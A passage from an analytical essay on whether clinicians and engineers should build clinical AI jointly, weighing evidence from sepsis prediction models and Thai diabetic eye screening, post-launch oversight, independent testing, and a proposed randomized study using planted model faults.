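But nobody randomly assigned staff to respond quickly or slowly. Staff on a ward with one nurse for every four patients will confirm alerts sooner than staff on a ward with one for every ten, but they will also give antibiotics sooner and notice sooner when a patient gets worse. Patients with typical symptoms may also be easier to recognise and to treat. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but they couldn't adjust for every difference between the groups.

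More importantly for integration, the TREWS study compared quick and slow responses to the same system. At most, it shows that responding promptly saves lives. It didn't test a version built without clinicians, so it can't show that the joint design made people respond. Several of the study's authors also had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells the technology (Medical Xpress, 2022).

Epic's first sepsis model did badly when outsiders tested it. In one study of 38,455 hospital stays, it caught a third of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. One likely reason is that it used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the predictions were partly based on what doctors already suspected. A sepsis specialist on the team might well have objected, and so might a careful statistician,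 since using information that reveals the answer is a well-known mistake in building prediction models.

Epic's second model, released in 2022, also makes it harder to credit integration alone. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same patients at four US health systems. It measured how often each version gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't, where guessing would give a result of 0.5. The first version's results ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, depending on the hospital, and the second's from 0.82 to 0.92.

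Epic had changed the type of model, addressed earlier criticisms of its method and let each hospital tune the model to its own records. These are mainly technical improvements, and it is unclear how closely the company worked with clinicians on either version. TREWS and the first Epic model also differed in their training data, their definition of sepsis and the hospitals that used them. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

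### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's experience in Thailand illustrates the risk of testing a model only in the laboratory. Its software looks for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, in photographs of the eye. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses in eleven Thai clinics, and found that conditions there affected both the software's performance and the nurses' work. For example, photographs taken without a dark room may be too poor for the software to read, and a nurse then has to decide what to tell the patient.

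Agyei includes this case in a discussion of unclear responsibility for clinical AI. It also shows how integration can help developers find problems. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the company did the fieldwork with Thailand's health ministry. Its researchers learned about the problems by visiting the clinics, although only after they had built the model.

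The software performed well in a later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. About 79% of the patients it flagged had the disease, compared with 76% of those flagged by eye specialists. It is unclear whether the fieldwork contributed to this result, because neither study compared clinics where researchers had worked with nurses to clinics where they hadn't. The software, the equipment and the choice of clinics may all have changed between the two studies. The first study also mainly described how nurses worked, while the second counted correct results.

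### Do clinicians stay involved after launch?

The Thai nurses were working with a system already in use, which is when a joint team may be most likely to break up. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a review of 12 clinical AI projects. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

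The article doesn't name the review, list the 12 studies or explain how the reviewers searched for them, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers found every relevant study or only a convenient few. By contrast, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) names the four databases searched, so others can repeat the search. Even if the 12 projects were a random sample, finding none with such a mechanism would be compatible with up to 22% of all projects having one.

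Yesil also goes from saying that no project *reported* continuing oversight to saying that monitoring was "entirely absent", which is a very different finding. A hospital might have a committee of doctors that meets monthly to discuss the model's errors, while the published study covers only the model's accuracy. To show that oversight was absent, the reviewers would have to ask each hospital who monitors the model, read the minutes of any meetings and check whether anyone acted on them.

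The reporting is likely to have gaps. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that studies describe the involvement of clinical staff inconsistently and often selectively. Reporting guidelines typically set a minimum level of detail (Evans, 2026), so researchers may leave out a committee that no checklist covers.

Some organisations do have such arrangements. Dr Luckraj, a former chief medical officer of Australia's national virtual care service, told Pulse+IT that one of its most valuable safeguards was a feedback loop for cases in which clinicians overrode the AI. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, which synthesised earlier reviews, concludes that oversight after launch exists but is poorly specified and unevenly practised. This conclusion is more defensible than Yesil's. Patients whose hospitals have no such arrangement are still at a disadvantage,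 and a company shouldn't assume that oversight exists just because nobody has reported its absence.

### The case against integration

Working together can make responsibility less clear. Suppose an engineer, a statistician and a safety physician spend a month agreeing on the cut-off at which a model labels a side-effect report as serious. If the model later fails to label a report of a death as serious, each can truthfully say that the others agreed to the cut-off. A handover from one group to another at least has a date and a document describing the model.

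Luckraj observes that organisations often split responsibility among technical, operational and clinical leaders, and considers the resulting ambiguity a clinical risk in itself. This is one experienced person's opinion, not a measurement, but regular joint meetings could make that risk worse.

People who helped build a model may also unintentionally judge it too kindly. Suppose a company will accept a model that misses no more than 5% of serious reports. In a test with 300 serious reports, the model misses 20, or 6.7%, and fails. The physician who advised the engineers reviews those 20 and decides that six were not serious. Each decision is defensible, since seriousness can be a matter of judgement. The model has now missed 14 of 294, or 4.8%, and passes, but the physician never looked for doubtful cases among the 280 reports it got right.

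The history of Epic's sepsis models offers mixed support for the worry that insiders flatter their own work. Wong and colleagues report discrepancies between Epic's own tests of its first model and tests by outsiders. For the second model, however, Epic reported scores of 0.83 to 0.86, similar to the outsiders' range of 0.82 to 0.92. The outsiders also found that when the second model was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

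The Penda studies support the same conclusion. Researchers from outside Penda and OpenAI led the later trial and also found that the tool improved clinicians' records. They added a rigorous measure of whether patients got better, and the benefit on that measure was much less certain.

### Joint development, independent testing

A company can have both cooperation and independence, because they are useful at different times. Engineers and physicians can define the problem, build the model and investigate faults together, while other people test the model and approve its use. Draft Annex 22 already separates staff who have seen the test data from those who train the model.

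In the example of the 300 reports, the company could have two physicians from outside the project decide which reports are serious before anyone runs the model. The physician who advised the engineers could still explain why the model missed 20 of them, which might help the engineers improve it, but couldn't change the test result.

Independent testers know less than the joint team about how staff will use the model. They might test a trial-screening model on complete, tidy records when the trial sites work from scanned letters. The joint team should therefore give the testers a written list of the failures it fears most. The testers should add to the list, since it will omit any failures the team hasn't thought of.

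When a model is tested matters as much as who tests it. Outsiders tested Epic's first model only after it had been widely installed in hospitals, and Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients. By August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version. Independent testing protects patients much better when a model must pass before a company can start using it.

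Responsibility can also stay clear in a joint team if the company assigns it to individuals. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that every model in a hospital have a named clinical owner and an oversight body with several kinds of expertise. The body approves what staff may use the model for and how they report problems, and the hospital keeps its own record of which version is running. With a named owner, everyone knows who decides if the engineer, the statistician and the physician disagree about the cut-off.

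The American Medical Association takes a similar view of the wider system, wanting physicians, developers and healthcare organisations to have distinct responsibilities, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The association represents doctors, who would benefit from sharing liability, but the principle is still sensible. Neither proposal comes with evidence that staff in such an arrangement know who is responsible.

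### A study that could settle the question

A company that runs the same patient-screening model at many trial sites could test this by randomly assigning each site to one of two arrangements. At handover sites, staff would get a training session, a manual and a phone number for technical help. Joint sites would get the same support, plus a weekly meeting where a named engineer, the investigator and the trial coordinator review the model's recent proposals and the incoming data.

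The joint sites would spend more time on the model, which could help even if the cooperation didn't. The handover sites should therefore get the same number of extra staff hours to check the model on their own. The two groups would also need separate engineers. Otherwise, an engineer who learned about a fault at a joint site would repair it at the handover sites too, and the difference between the groups would disappear.

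The researchers would then plant faults in the model's handling of fictional patients, so that no real patient would be wrongly enrolled or left out. Staff would know faults were coming, but not when. The choice of faults matters because the argument for integration predicts a particular pattern.

| Planted fault | Who could recognise it |
|---|---|
| The model stops receiving a third of the laboratory results | An engineer alone, from the amount of incoming data |
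| The model proposes patients who take a drug that the protocol forbids | A physician alone, from the patient's record |
| After an update, the model reads "no history of stroke" as a stroke, but only in notes from one clinic | Probably both together, since the engineer knows what changed and the physician knows that those patients are healthy |

If joint sites do better because people combine what they know, their advantage should be greatest for the third kind of fault. If joint sites find all three kinds sooner by about the same amount, the people there may just be paying more attention.

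The main result would be the time between planting a fault and somebody reporting it. The researchers should also count false alarms, because a site that stops the model every week will catch most faults but recruit few patients. To see whether staff make better use of advice, they could separately measure how often staff accept correct proposals and how often they reject wrong ones.

To measure accountability, the researchers would ask each person privately who can stop the model that day. If six people work with the model at one site, and four name the investigator and two name the engineer, then seven of the 15 possible pairs of people agree, or 47%. The researchers should then check that the person named most often knows they have this role and has the system access to carry it out, because even perfect agreement would do harm if that person couldn't stop the model.

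The study could be fairly small. If staff at handover sites find 40% of faults within a week and staff at joint sites find 65%, a study of about 56 sites with three faults each would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. This estimate allows for staff at some sites being generally more alert than staff at others.

Measuring harm to patients would take far more people. If 2% of patients come to harm and integration lowers this to 1.5%, the researchers would need about 11,000 patients in each group, and more if patients at the same site tend to have similar results. They could instead count how many fictional patients the model wrongly proposes before staff find the fault. If it wrongly proposes three a day, finding the fault after two days instead of 12 would prevent 30 such errors. An investigator would catch some of these errors anyway, so preventing 30 errors would not mean preventing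 30 injuries, but the count is a much closer measure of patient safety than a survey of whether staff liked the meetings.

Because every site would use the same finished model, this study couldn't show whether joint teams define problems better. To test that, a company would have to randomly assign whole projects to joint or handover teams before anyone starts building, and few companies have enough projects. With 15 in each group, only a very large difference could be distinguished from chance, such as nine handover projects needing a redesign compared with two joint ones. Several companies could pool their projects if they were willing to tell one another about their failures.

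The researchers should also publish in advance which results would count against integration. If joint sites are no faster at finding faults that take both kinds of knowledge to detect, the company could spend the engineers' time on automatic checks instead. If they are faster but their staff disagree more about who is in charge, the company should keep the weekly meetings and name one person who can stop the model.
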